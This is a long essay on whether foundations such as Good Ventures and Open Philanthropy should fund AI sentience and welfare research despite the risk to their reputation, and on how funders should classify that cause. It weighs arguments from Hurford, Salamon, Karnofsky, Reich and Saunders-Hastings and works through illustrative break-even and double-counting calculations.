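Handing a bad grant over to a new donor makes it a good one if that donor is careful. If the new donor is careless, leaving the work unfunded would have been slightly better.

Donors may also overestimate how much of the harm would stay with a new funder, as Moskovitz learned from his association with Bankman-Fried. When the large donor declines, almost nothing is lost if another funder takes over the next day, but the full value of the research is lost if nobody is willing to. A donor who declines for this reason should therefore help find a replacement by sharing its investigations and introducing researchers to other funders.

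### Goodwill as a budget

Peter Hurford (2014), in *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely*, argued that people have a limited supply of goodwill for odd ideas and should use it where it does the most good. Someone who asks friends to give away half their income, become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen after death and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance, but pushing just one of those ideas might work. Social psychologists call a similar concept idiosyncrasy credits.

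For a foundation, this would mean picking one or two strange causes and being conventional about the rest. Hurford also suggested that effective altruists separate their causes more, for example by leaving AI risk to a specialised institute. Good Ventures did something similar when it continued to fund AI safety but declined to fund work on digital minds.

Hurford was sceptical of his own evidence, and readers added several objections. An unusual opinion puts some people off but makes others listen more closely, so the supply of goodwill isn't fixed. One reader argued that a new idea mostly needs influential early supporters, and that such people judge ideas by their content and have little interest in anyone who holds only conventional views. The advice also suits advocates better than researchers, who must find out what is true before trying to persuade anyone.

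In reply, Hurford said that famous people can get away with being odder because their achievements have already earned them a hearing. This complicates the break-even calculation, because a large donor loses more from any given percentage of damage, but a long record of sensible grants may make the percentage smaller. For the donor with 600 units at stake to be as free as the one with 20, its record would have to cut the percentage to a thirtieth of the small donor's, which seems a lot to expect.

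By 2022 Hurford thought the movement had enough credibility to "afford to be weird". He now considered its weirdness an asset because it had drawn attention to subjects that everyone else disregarded, including digital sentience. FTX's collapse that same year destroyed much of the movement's credibility. Estimates of how much weirdness the public will tolerate can evidently become outdated within months.

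### Reputation, PR and conscience

Anna Salamon (2021) argued in *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* that trying to guess what will upset people leads to confused and harmful decisions. In her account, people protect a reputation by keeping to a fixed standard and making sure others know it, as the Lannisters in *Game of Thrones* do by always paying their debts. Managing PR means predicting which words or actions will make people angry, especially in the media, and avoiding them. This task has no natural end, and Salamon thinks it encourages "self-reinforcing fears of shadows".

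A later reviewer accepted that one task is bounded and the other isn't, but was less sure that "honour" and "PR" are the right names for them. Salamon's example of the gentlemen of 1800 who fought duels to defend their honour raises another doubt. Some of those men died, so a fixed standard can still be a terrible one.

Her distinction is still useful to a funder. A foundation's standard might be to pay only for careful work on important questions, publish every grant and never claim more than the evidence supports. A study of whether language models have anything like pain can meet that standard even if many people laugh at it, but a grant to a campaigner who tells lonely users that their chatbots love them cannot meet it, even if no journalist ever notices.

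Donors may also decline a grant because they can't stand behind it. Researchers have no right to a particular donor's money. Moskovitz told Habryka that he was "only trying to get back into integrity" with his own values. Respecting that choice is also practical, because a donor who never believed in a project will defend it badly and may leave at the first hostile headline, when the grantee most needs support.

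But this justification depends on what the donor actually thinks of the work. A donor who thinks the research is excellent and fears only ridicule can't appeal to conscience, and has to show that the ridicule would do real damage.

### Costs that nobody can check

In December 2022 effective altruists were arguing about Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that one of their organisations had bought as a venue for events. Some thought people should ignore optics when making decisions, because optics are hard to predict and easy to twist to support what one already wants. *You should factor optics into EV calculations* (2022) replies that the same is true of almost everything the movement estimates, except aid programmes tested in trials. It adds that optics affect who joins a movement and what beliefs they bring.

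That is a fair reply, because a donor who is willing to guess the chance that AI systems will suffer has no principled reason not to guess what a senator will think.

Guesses about reputation are biased toward caution, though, because people badly want others' approval and can picture a humiliating headline more easily than a discovery that never happens. A small chance of disaster can then be enough to stop a grant. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 2% chance by intuition, yet the right decision can depend on the difference. For the large donor, a 0.1% chance of losing all 600 units of its other work is an expected loss of 0.6, so a grant worth 6 is still a good idea. A 2% chance is an expected loss of 12, which makes the same grant a mistake.

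Experiments would be least useful to a large donor, which needs them most. Its limit of 1% corresponds to a fall in public support from 63% to about 62.4%, and a study would need about 92,000 people in each group to detect that. A large donor will therefore nearly always decide on a hunch. It also won't learn afterwards whether the hunch was right, because nobody can see which meetings it would have lost had it been less cautious.

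A donor who stops funding whatever critics mock gives them a veto. They can end the funding without showing that the research is bad, and success may encourage them to attack something else. If the donor withdraws for fear of mockery, critics can have this effect without saying anything. Still, critics are sometimes right, and a donor who never gave way would learn nothing from them. A sensible donor will ask whether the critics have given a reason that would matter even if they had put it politely.

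Stigma can also sustain itself when many people think a question is silly because nobody respectable studies it, and respectable people avoid it because no donor will pay them. One commenter in the 2024 debate thought wild animal welfare had overcome this stigma, arguing that the early arguments for it were very risky for PR, but that the Wild Animal Initiative would never have existed without them and most outsiders now see it as an ordinary scientific group. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that donors may be wrong to treat today's embarrassment as permanent. Donors who are each afraid to go first can also fund the work jointly, as the three funders of the Digital Sentience Consortium did.

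If Habryka is right that people respect funders who follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion, refusing also has a reputational cost. Suppose that declining the grant destroys a fraction r of the donor's other work, because some potential allies decide that the donor cares more about appearances than about the truth. The donor should then fund the research if D − fP > −rP, so the limit on f rises to D/P + r. If r is 1%, the large donor's limit doubles from 1% to 2%. Moskovitz believed that unusual causes had put off more donors than they attracted, which would make r small and f large. The result depends heavily on which of them is right.

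### Risks that only foundations can take

In 2016 Karnofsky argued for "hits-based" giving, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. On this view, a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is as good as one certain to prevent 500.

Karnofsky expected the best grants to look bad at first. Experts would be sceptical, the evidence would be thin, and most of the supporters might be the funder's own friends. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He thought the government and other funders had neglected that research because it was controversial. He also feared that staff would avoid good grants that were hard to explain in public, so Open Philanthropy had different people write the public explanations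 after the decision-makers approved the basic idea.

His examples show that a great success can begin in controversy, but not that controversy predicts success, because people remember the pill and have forgotten most of the grants that embarrassed a donor and achieved nothing. His reasoning about rare successes also applies to rare disasters. If a 1% chance of a success that does 600 units of good counts as 6 units of good, a 1% chance of a scandal that does 600 units of harm counts as 6 units of harm, and the two cancel out.

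The philosopher Rob Reich goes further than Karnofsky and argues that risk-taking helps justify the existence of foundations in a democracy. Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he points out that customers can put a company out of business and voters can remove a politician, but nobody can vote out a foundation. Taxpayers also subsidise charitable giving, which cost the US federal government more than $50 billion in revenue in 2016. In his view, which he calls the discovery argument, foundations can justify this freedom by funding long, risky experiments that companies and governments avoid. Andrew Carnegie, for example, helped build more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917, and towns later took over the cost of running them.

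Reich had made the case some years earlier, in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). The essay also includes a "pluralism argument" that foundations can weaken government orthodoxy by letting more people decide what counts as a public good.

Both arguments apply fairly well to AI sentience research. Several US states have passed laws on AI personhood although nobody has a reliable test for sentience, and an elected official has little to gain by funding one. A foundation that avoids the subject because voters would ridicule it is acting like an elected official, even though it doesn't depend on votes.

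But Reich was defending foundations in general, and his argument doesn't establish which risks any one of them should take. Good Ventures takes plenty of other risks. Reich was also thinking mainly of social policies that a government might later adopt, and it is harder to imagine a government adopting a theory of machine pain than a public library. He concedes that foundations may in practice be as timid as their critics believe, in which case he writes "so much the worse for foundations".

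### Donor power

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings is more suspicious of donors' freedom. She told Wisehart (2022), in *Emma Saunders-Hastings*, that giving can do good and still damage democracy. It can let rich people control decisions that citizens should share, and make beneficiaries defer to a donor's idea of what is good for them. She gave the example of the Gates Foundation, which offered money to US states applying for federal education grants if they could show that their plans matched its priorities for reform.

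If she is right, a foundation shouldn't treat bad press only as a cost to minimise or ignore, because it is one of the few ways the public can object to what the foundation does. A donor who learns to disregard it becomes even less accountable. Accountability is a better reason to listen to critics than fear of embarrassment, but it also requires the donor to answer them rather than quietly drop the subject.

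Declining to fund something doesn't remove the donor's power either. When one foundation provides most of the money in an area, its refusal helps determine what everyone else will know. Saunders-Hastings, in an exchange about Theodore Lechterman's *The Tyranny of Generosity*, worries that large conditional gifts can close off options before the public can consider them. Refusing to fund a whole field can do the same, by leaving legislators little evidence about AI sentience on which to base a law.

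One of her remedies is to give donors less control by restricting the tax deduction to gifts without conditions. A donor could follow the same principle by funding a university centre and letting it choose its own questions. But people may still blame the donor, as Moskovitz's team warned him.

Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* objects that Reich's argument leaves experiments to people rich enough to endow a foundation. It proposes taxing philanthropists to fund a public contest in which a jury or a lottery picks the winners. A foundation could try this on a small scale by asking a jury of citizens, some of them sceptics, to choose among sound proposals on AI sentience. A panel of fellow donors wouldn't make the choice democratic. Saunders-Hastings calls even circles of middle-class donors who decide together "highly deliberative aristocratic" bodies.

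### Five tests for a reputational worry

These arguments suggest five questions for a donor who is inclined to decline a grant because of how it would look:

- Is the harm specific? "People will think it's weird" is too vague. The donor should be able to say who would think what, and what those people would then stop doing.
- Is there evidence for it? Hostile articles show that critics dislike a subject. Lost meetings or withdrawn donations would show that their dislike does damage.
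- Would other people bear it? Damage to other people's good work is a moral reason to hold back. A donor's own discomfort is a preference, which the donor may act on but shouldn't describe as a sacrifice for the movement.
- Would it remain after better communication? A clearer title or a better spokesperson may cost much less than giving up the research.
- Will the donor state it openly? Other people can then check the reasoning, and other funders won't mistake the refusal for a judgement on the work.

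The answers help a donor estimate f honestly, but the donor still has to compare that estimate with the limit. A worry that is vague and unsupported by evidence should add very little to the estimate.

A foundation that says publicly that a subject embarrasses it will add to the stigma, and Moskovitz thought critics would use any further details against him. But a donor can be open about its reasons without listing every grant it turned down. It can say that the obstacle is its own position rather than the quality of the research, name the kind of harm it fears, and explain what would change its mind. Good Ventures never said publicly what would lead it to reconsider.

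The main worries about AI sentience research do unevenly on the other four tests:

| Worry | Specific | Evidence of harm | Who bears it | Whether communication helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The donor looks gullible about chatbots | Yes | Little | Mostly the donor | Partly |
| People come to believe that only conscious AI is dangerous | Yes | None so far | AI safety groups | Probably a good deal |
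| Critics use the grant against AI safety | Only if the donor can name the audience | Attacks, but no measured loss of support | AI safety groups | Partly |
| The donor seems to serve AI companies | Yes | Some donors have a real conflict of interest | The donor and the grantees | Only if the donor's conduct changes too |

The risk of looking gullible is a weak reason not to fund this research unless the donor's other work depends on their personal credibility. That might be true of a philanthropist who regularly meets legislators about AI policy, but it is hardly true of one who mostly pays for malaria nets. Funding some researchers who doubt that AI can be conscious would reduce the risk and probably improve the research.

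The worry about *Terminator* scenarios is a better kind of reason not to fund, because the harm would fall on people who had no say in the grant. But it is an odd reason to pass the work to another donor, since the research would give people the same idea whoever paid for it. The worry would also be fairly cheap to test, by having some people read about AI sentience research and then asking both them and people who hadn't read about it what makes AI dangerous.

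Critics have used AI welfare against AI safety, but only the extra damage a grant would cause counts against making it. That damage is probably small for a funder like Good Ventures, which critics have long targeted. A donor who has so far avoided controversy risks more, but may also have less AI safety work at stake.

The suspicion that a donor serves AI companies is different, because it may be correct. If a donor's fortune depends on an AI company, the public has good reason to ask who chooses the researchers and whether they can publish unwelcome results. The donor should disclose the stake, let independent people choose the grantees, and promise the grantees that they can publish whatever they find. Staying out of the field would avoid the embarrassment but leave more of the research to the companies' own staff.

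Some critics say the money should go to people and animals who certainly suffer. This is an objection to the research itself and belongs in the estimate of D, though donors sometimes treat it as a PR problem. A donor who finds it convincing should decline because other work would do more good, and should say so.

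## Whether donor appetite should decide how AI welfare is classified

When Good Ventures became willing to fund work on digital minds again in October 2025, Open Philanthropy's staff still had to decide how to classify it. They could have put it under AI risk, animal welfare or science, or given it its own category. Whether donors' tolerance should affect that choice depends on the purpose of the categories.

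### What a funder uses categories for

One use of classification is to group causes that depend on the same assumptions. For example, a donor who believes that hens' suffering doesn't matter can skip all cage-free campaigns. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* takes a similar approach, modeling how someone torn between several worldviews might divide their money. AI welfare depends on the assumption that AI systems have, or could have, interests that count. A donor's reputation doesn't make that assumption any more or less likely to be true, so it is irrelevant to this use of classification.

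Categories also let a funder compare like with like. Without them, the choice of unit can reverse the result, as Open Philanthropy showed in a 2018 update on how it allocated money. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a hen matters 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. If the donor counts in human lives, a hen is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and a campaign that helps enough hens will beat most charities for people. If the donor counts in hens, a human is worth either 100 hens or an astronomical number of them, so the average is astronomical and charities for people always come out ahead.

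A donor who is unsure whether AI systems matter morally will find it hard to compare AI welfare projects with malaria nets, which is a good reason to compare the AI welfare projects with one another first. Reputation can affect how much good a particular donor ends up doing, but not the unit used to measure that good.

A third use is to assign expertise. Karnofsky found in 2016 that a cause benefited greatly from having one full-time specialist and one to three colleagues who could give informed feedback, and that further staff usually added much less. Reputation matters a little here, because a controversial cause needs someone who can explain it to journalists as well as understand the neuroscience, and some good candidates would rather not have it on their CV.

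Reputation matters most when a funder divides its budget, because the donor owns the money and suffers much of the reputational damage. Open Philanthropy gave its specialists fairly stable budgets so they could plan ahead without comparing every grant with every other cause. These budgets also affect who benefits when a donor loses interest in something. According to one commenter in the 2024 forum debate, money that Good Ventures withdrew from parts of farm animal welfare would go to other work on farm animals.

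Even a funder that ignored reputation would have trouble classifying AI welfare, and there is a respectable argument for splitting it in two, regardless of whether donors find the subject embarrassing. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (Birnbaum, 2026) separates the case for helping AI systems that might exist soon from the case for influencing how a far larger number fare in the distant future. Someone could accept either case and reject the other. The near-term case resembles the one for helping insects, since in both a donor probably has to take low probabilities of consciousness seriously. The far-future case is closer to AI safety because, as Birnbaum points out, much of the enormous value people attach to preventing an AI catastrophe plausibly depends on future digital populations having lives that matter.

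### Why appetite makes a bad category

A classification of causes based on Good Ventures' willingness to fund them would have dropped AI welfare in June 2024 and restored it 15 months later, although the assumptions behind the cause hadn't changed. During those months, the Navigation Fund helped launch a funding round for the same work, so the two foundations would have needed different classifications.

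AI improved a good deal in that time, and more capable systems may be more likely to have interests. But that is a reason to revise the estimate of how large the problem is, and the revision would apply equally to every donor.

Classifying causes by donor appetite would also make a donor's refusal to fund a cause look like a fact about the cause itself. Coefficient Giving describes its Animal-Inclusive worldview as extending moral concern to "non-human animals", which excludes AI systems if read literally, and its descriptions of the other three worldviews don't mention them either. It published these descriptions in an explainer late in 2025, less than three months after Good Ventures changed its position. Klemin (2025) announced the explainer in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter* that December. The omission may mean nothing, because each description is a sentence long and Coefficient Giving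 calls its list incomplete. But an outsider can't tell whether the staff thought AI welfare unimportant, hadn't yet decided where to put it, or had got used to leaving it out.

Such omissions can last. Rethink Priorities argues that effective altruists have "reified" their cause areas, treating divisions that arose partly by accident as natural. The movement began with global health and later added animals and catastrophic risks, influenced by which research was available and which cities early members lived in. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2% of the movement's work on setting priorities in 2025 compared specific projects across causes. The rest went into choosing between cause areas or between projects within them. Rethink Priorities offers a tool for comparing projects across causes, so it has an interest in arguing that such comparisons are lacking, but its history of the categories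 is plausible. If where a few early members lived could help fix the categories for over a decade, a donor's bad year might do the same.

### Why a funder might count it anyway

Budget categories are administrative tools, like a company's departments, and don't need to reflect deep truths about the world. Karnofsky's reasons for spreading money across worldviews were partly practical. With staff in many causes, Open Philanthropy could expand quickly in whichever one later looked strongest. Open Philanthropy would also be useful to donors with different values, who might then recommend it to others. He also mentioned morale and recruitment.

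However, these are reasons to support several worldviews, and Karnofsky defined each worldview by a set of beliefs. He didn't propose moving a cause from one worldview to another because donors would like it better there.

The 2018 update came closer to doing so. Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into "buckets", including some that none of its worldviews required. It expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy. It planned to fund science partly because knowing the field would help it build relationships with new donors. Roughly another 10% of its money would go to "straightforward charity", meaning help for less fortunate people that needed no exotic reasoning to justify it. Karnofsky saw some appeal in explaining this as "clear, costly, credible signaling of the right values". He thought a version of himself who knew less about AI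 risk would distrust him without it. Tuna, Moskovitz and the other board members generally didn't share this reasoning but agreed the bucket was important.

Appearances therefore influenced Open Philanthropy's budget long before 2024. But it labelled these buckets as practical choices and used them to add conventional giving. Adding a respectable cause doesn't imply that the others are worthless, but leaving out an embarrassing one can easily suggest that it is. The precedent gives decent support for considering appearances when choosing a budget line, but much weaker support for denying that a cause exists.

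A better argument for considering appetite is that a cause gets nothing if the staff responsible for its category won't defend it. A funder might have one team for animals and another for AI risk. On philosophical grounds, a $2 million programme on the welfare of current AI systems might belong with the animal team. But that team might rank the programme last because it thinks the money should go to hens, while the AI risk team would gladly fund it because it might explain why models misbehave. Anyone who cared about AI welfare would send the proposal to the AI risk team, even though that team would favour the studies most relevant to safety.

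Classifying a cause also cannot make a donor fund it. If Good Ventures' funders disliked a category, the staff could keep it on the list for years without giving it any money.

### How stigma gets counted twice

80,000 Hours warns that using the scale, solvability and neglectedness framework informally can lead to double counting. Stigma makes double counting especially easy because it affects several parts of the calculation.

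Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving 1% of the problem is worth 1,000 units of good. If nobody found AI welfare ridiculous, the field would have $20 million a year, and every 1% increase in its resources would solve 0.1% of the problem. A $200,000 grant would then increase those resources by 1% and do 100 units of good.

With stigma, other donors stay away, so the field has only $5 million and the same grant increases its funding by 4%. Some good researchers also avoid the subject, and officials ignore some of the findings, so each 1% increase solves only 0.05% of the problem. The grant therefore solves 0.2% of the problem, worth 200 units. Stigma doubles the grant's value in this example because the lack of other funding outweighs the slower progress. If stigma had instead cut progress to 0.01% for each 1% increase, the grant would be worth only 40 units.

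The donor still has to subtract any harm to its other work. Say the grant would cost the donor's AI safety grantees some meetings with officials, a loss of 30 units. That leaves a net value of 170. But an adviser whose task is to estimate "the cost of stigma" might include the missing researchers and the ignored findings as well. Without those problems the grant would have done 400 units of good instead of 200, so the adviser subtracts another 200:

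| | Stigma counted once | Stigma counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct value, already reduced by missing researchers and ignored findings | 200 | 200 |
| Subtracted again for missing researchers and ignored findings | 0 | 200 |
| Subtracted for harm to the donor's other work | 30 | 30 |
| **Net value** | **170** | **−30** |

The adviser would reject a good grant because of an accounting error. A supporter of AI welfare could make the opposite mistake by treating the field's neglect as an opportunity and forgetting that stigma also slows progress, and would then value the grant at 400 units, twice what it is worth.

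These errors are harder to spot when funders use points. On the logarithmic scale that 80,000 Hours uses, taking off two points for "reputation" cuts the grant's value from 200 units to 20. This percentage reduction is the wrong way to represent lost meetings, since a larger grant may not lead to more of them being lost. The donor should convert the score back into units before subtracting the harm.

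80,000 Hours has changed its framework in a way that helps a little. It used to score solvability qualitatively, and now estimates what share of a problem would be solved if the resources devoted to it doubled. A vague feeling that a subject is disreputable can easily lower a qualitative score. To lower a percentage, someone has to claim that ridicule reduces progress from, say, 10% to 5%, and other people can ask why.

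Each effect of stigma should be counted in only one place. Money that other donors withhold belongs under neglectedness, and the reluctance of researchers and officials to get involved belongs under solvability. If ridicule also discourages companies from taking precautions, the resulting increase in the problem's size belongs under scale. Harm to the donor's other work should stay out of the cause's score because it varies by donor, and each donor can compare it with its own break-even limit. The donor's personal discomfort belongs in a note about what that donor is willing to fund.

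### Classify by assumptions and record donors' limits separately

A funder could classify AI welfare by the assumptions behind it and keep a separate record of which donors won't fund it and, with their permission, why. In October 2025, the funder would have changed only Good Ventures' entry, from "not funding" to "open to recommendations".

Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, shows how this could be done. The fund pools donations and divides them among other charitable funds. Its model first estimates what each of those funds achieves over six time periods and under eight attitudes to risk. It then applies moral weights, such as how much a shrimp counts compared with a person, so staff can try a different moral view without redoing the estimates. The recommended split draws on 14 worldviews. A donor's limits could be applied as a final step.

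Rethink Priorities already treats one limit in roughly this way. It leaves out political giving and explains that US law doesn't allow it to be included. Readers are unlikely to conclude that politics is unimportant. They would be equally unlikely to conclude that about AI welfare if a funder wrote "our main donor doesn't want to be associated with this" beside it, though few donors would like such a note. A record of donors' limits also depends on what donors will disclose, and Moskovitz deliberately said little about specific decisions.

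The larger weakness is that an accurate list doesn't bring in any money. The Cross-Cause Fund doesn't cover research on AI sentience, although Rethink Priorities works on AI consciousness. The fund supports existing funds that have a strong track record, can absorb a lot of money this year and have usable data on cost-effectiveness. It doesn't yet cover funds for research. These rules are sensible for a new product, but they disadvantage a field that donors used to avoid. With few past grants, the field has little chance to build a record, so old refusals can keep money away even after everyone has stopped being embarrassed.

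Better numbers may not be available soon either. Birnbaum expects a fully quantitative comparison of digital minds with other causes to be fairly uninformative for now. Researchers can put a guess about how many AI systems will have interests into a model, but the resulting allocation would mostly depend on that guess.

### Classify by who will pay

A funder could instead put AI welfare in whichever category attracts willing donors. The best argument for this is that a field this small can't wait for philosophers to agree on its proper category. Willing donors are also more likely to stay when the criticism starts. Coefficient Giving already lets donors support individual funds and advises those who ask on how to divide money between them, so a donor can support consciousness science without forming an opinion about shrimp welfare.

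Letting donor appetite decide the category is a problem because categories have different standards for funding. Suppose the animal team can fund anything that does at least 5 units of good per $1,000, while the AI risk team has so many good proposals that it funds only those that do at least 8. A study that does 6 would get a grant only if its donor prefers the animal label, so it could lose its funding when the donor's preference changes, even if the study is no worse.

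Fixed budgets cause a similar problem even when causes stay in the same category. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, shows that giving each cause area a set sum every year implies inconsistent views about the causes' relative value. In an invented example, an extra $1 million buys 10 units of good for animals or 5 for AI safety this year, and next year the figures are reversed. A funder could gain 5 units in each cause by moving $1 million from safety to animals this year and back next year, but fixed budgets prevent this. Sempere thinks trades between worldviews could probably fix the problem, though finding the right ones would take much better estimates. Such trades would be even harder to arrange if causes kept changing categories to suit their donors.

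Classifying causes by who funds them also leaves out any cause that nobody currently wants to fund. A new donor reading the list would see only what existing donors like, and could easily miss the neglected work where their money would be most useful.

### Keep a separate fund for work that no category accepts

The third possibility is a small fund for proposals that every other team turns down because they don't fit. The 2018 update makes a good argument for one, which Open Philanthropy called the "outlier opportunities" principle. It imagined a funder who could do the equivalent of improving five years of human life per dollar through cage-free campaigns, but only one year per $500 through the best ordinary charities for people. The funder then finds a rare chance to improve two million years of human life for $1 million, or two years per dollar. This is less than half as good as the hen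 campaigns, but 1,000 times better than the usual options for helping people. Open Philanthropy saw a strong intuitive case for taking the chance anyway.

It also suggested that a funder's first spending on a cause might often be an opportunity of this kind, because it pays for someone to learn the field and find the best grants. AI sentience research could benefit from such spending and wouldn't need much. One per cent of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 was probably more than the whole field spent that year.

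But a fund for rejected work might group AI sentience with wild animals, insects and gene editing, which have little in common except that they make some people uncomfortable. Its manager would have no common standard for comparing them and couldn't be an expert in all of them. Critics would find the funder's oddest grants in one place. Other teams might also become less willing to fund such work themselves. AI risk staff funded the Montreal project on AI consciousness in 2021, but they might have passed it along if a special fund had existed.

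The fund would also need its own donors, because Moskovitz would presumably feel just as responsible for a grant he disliked if his money paid for it under the label "miscellaneous".

A time limit would prevent some of this. For example, the fund could stop supporting a project after three years unless another team adopted it. Three years of grants could give an AI sentience programme some of the track record that Rethink Priorities' model requires, and let the AI risk and animal teams judge it by more than its label. Longview's digital minds programme already does a similar job for AI sentience, without putting it in the same fund as work on insects.
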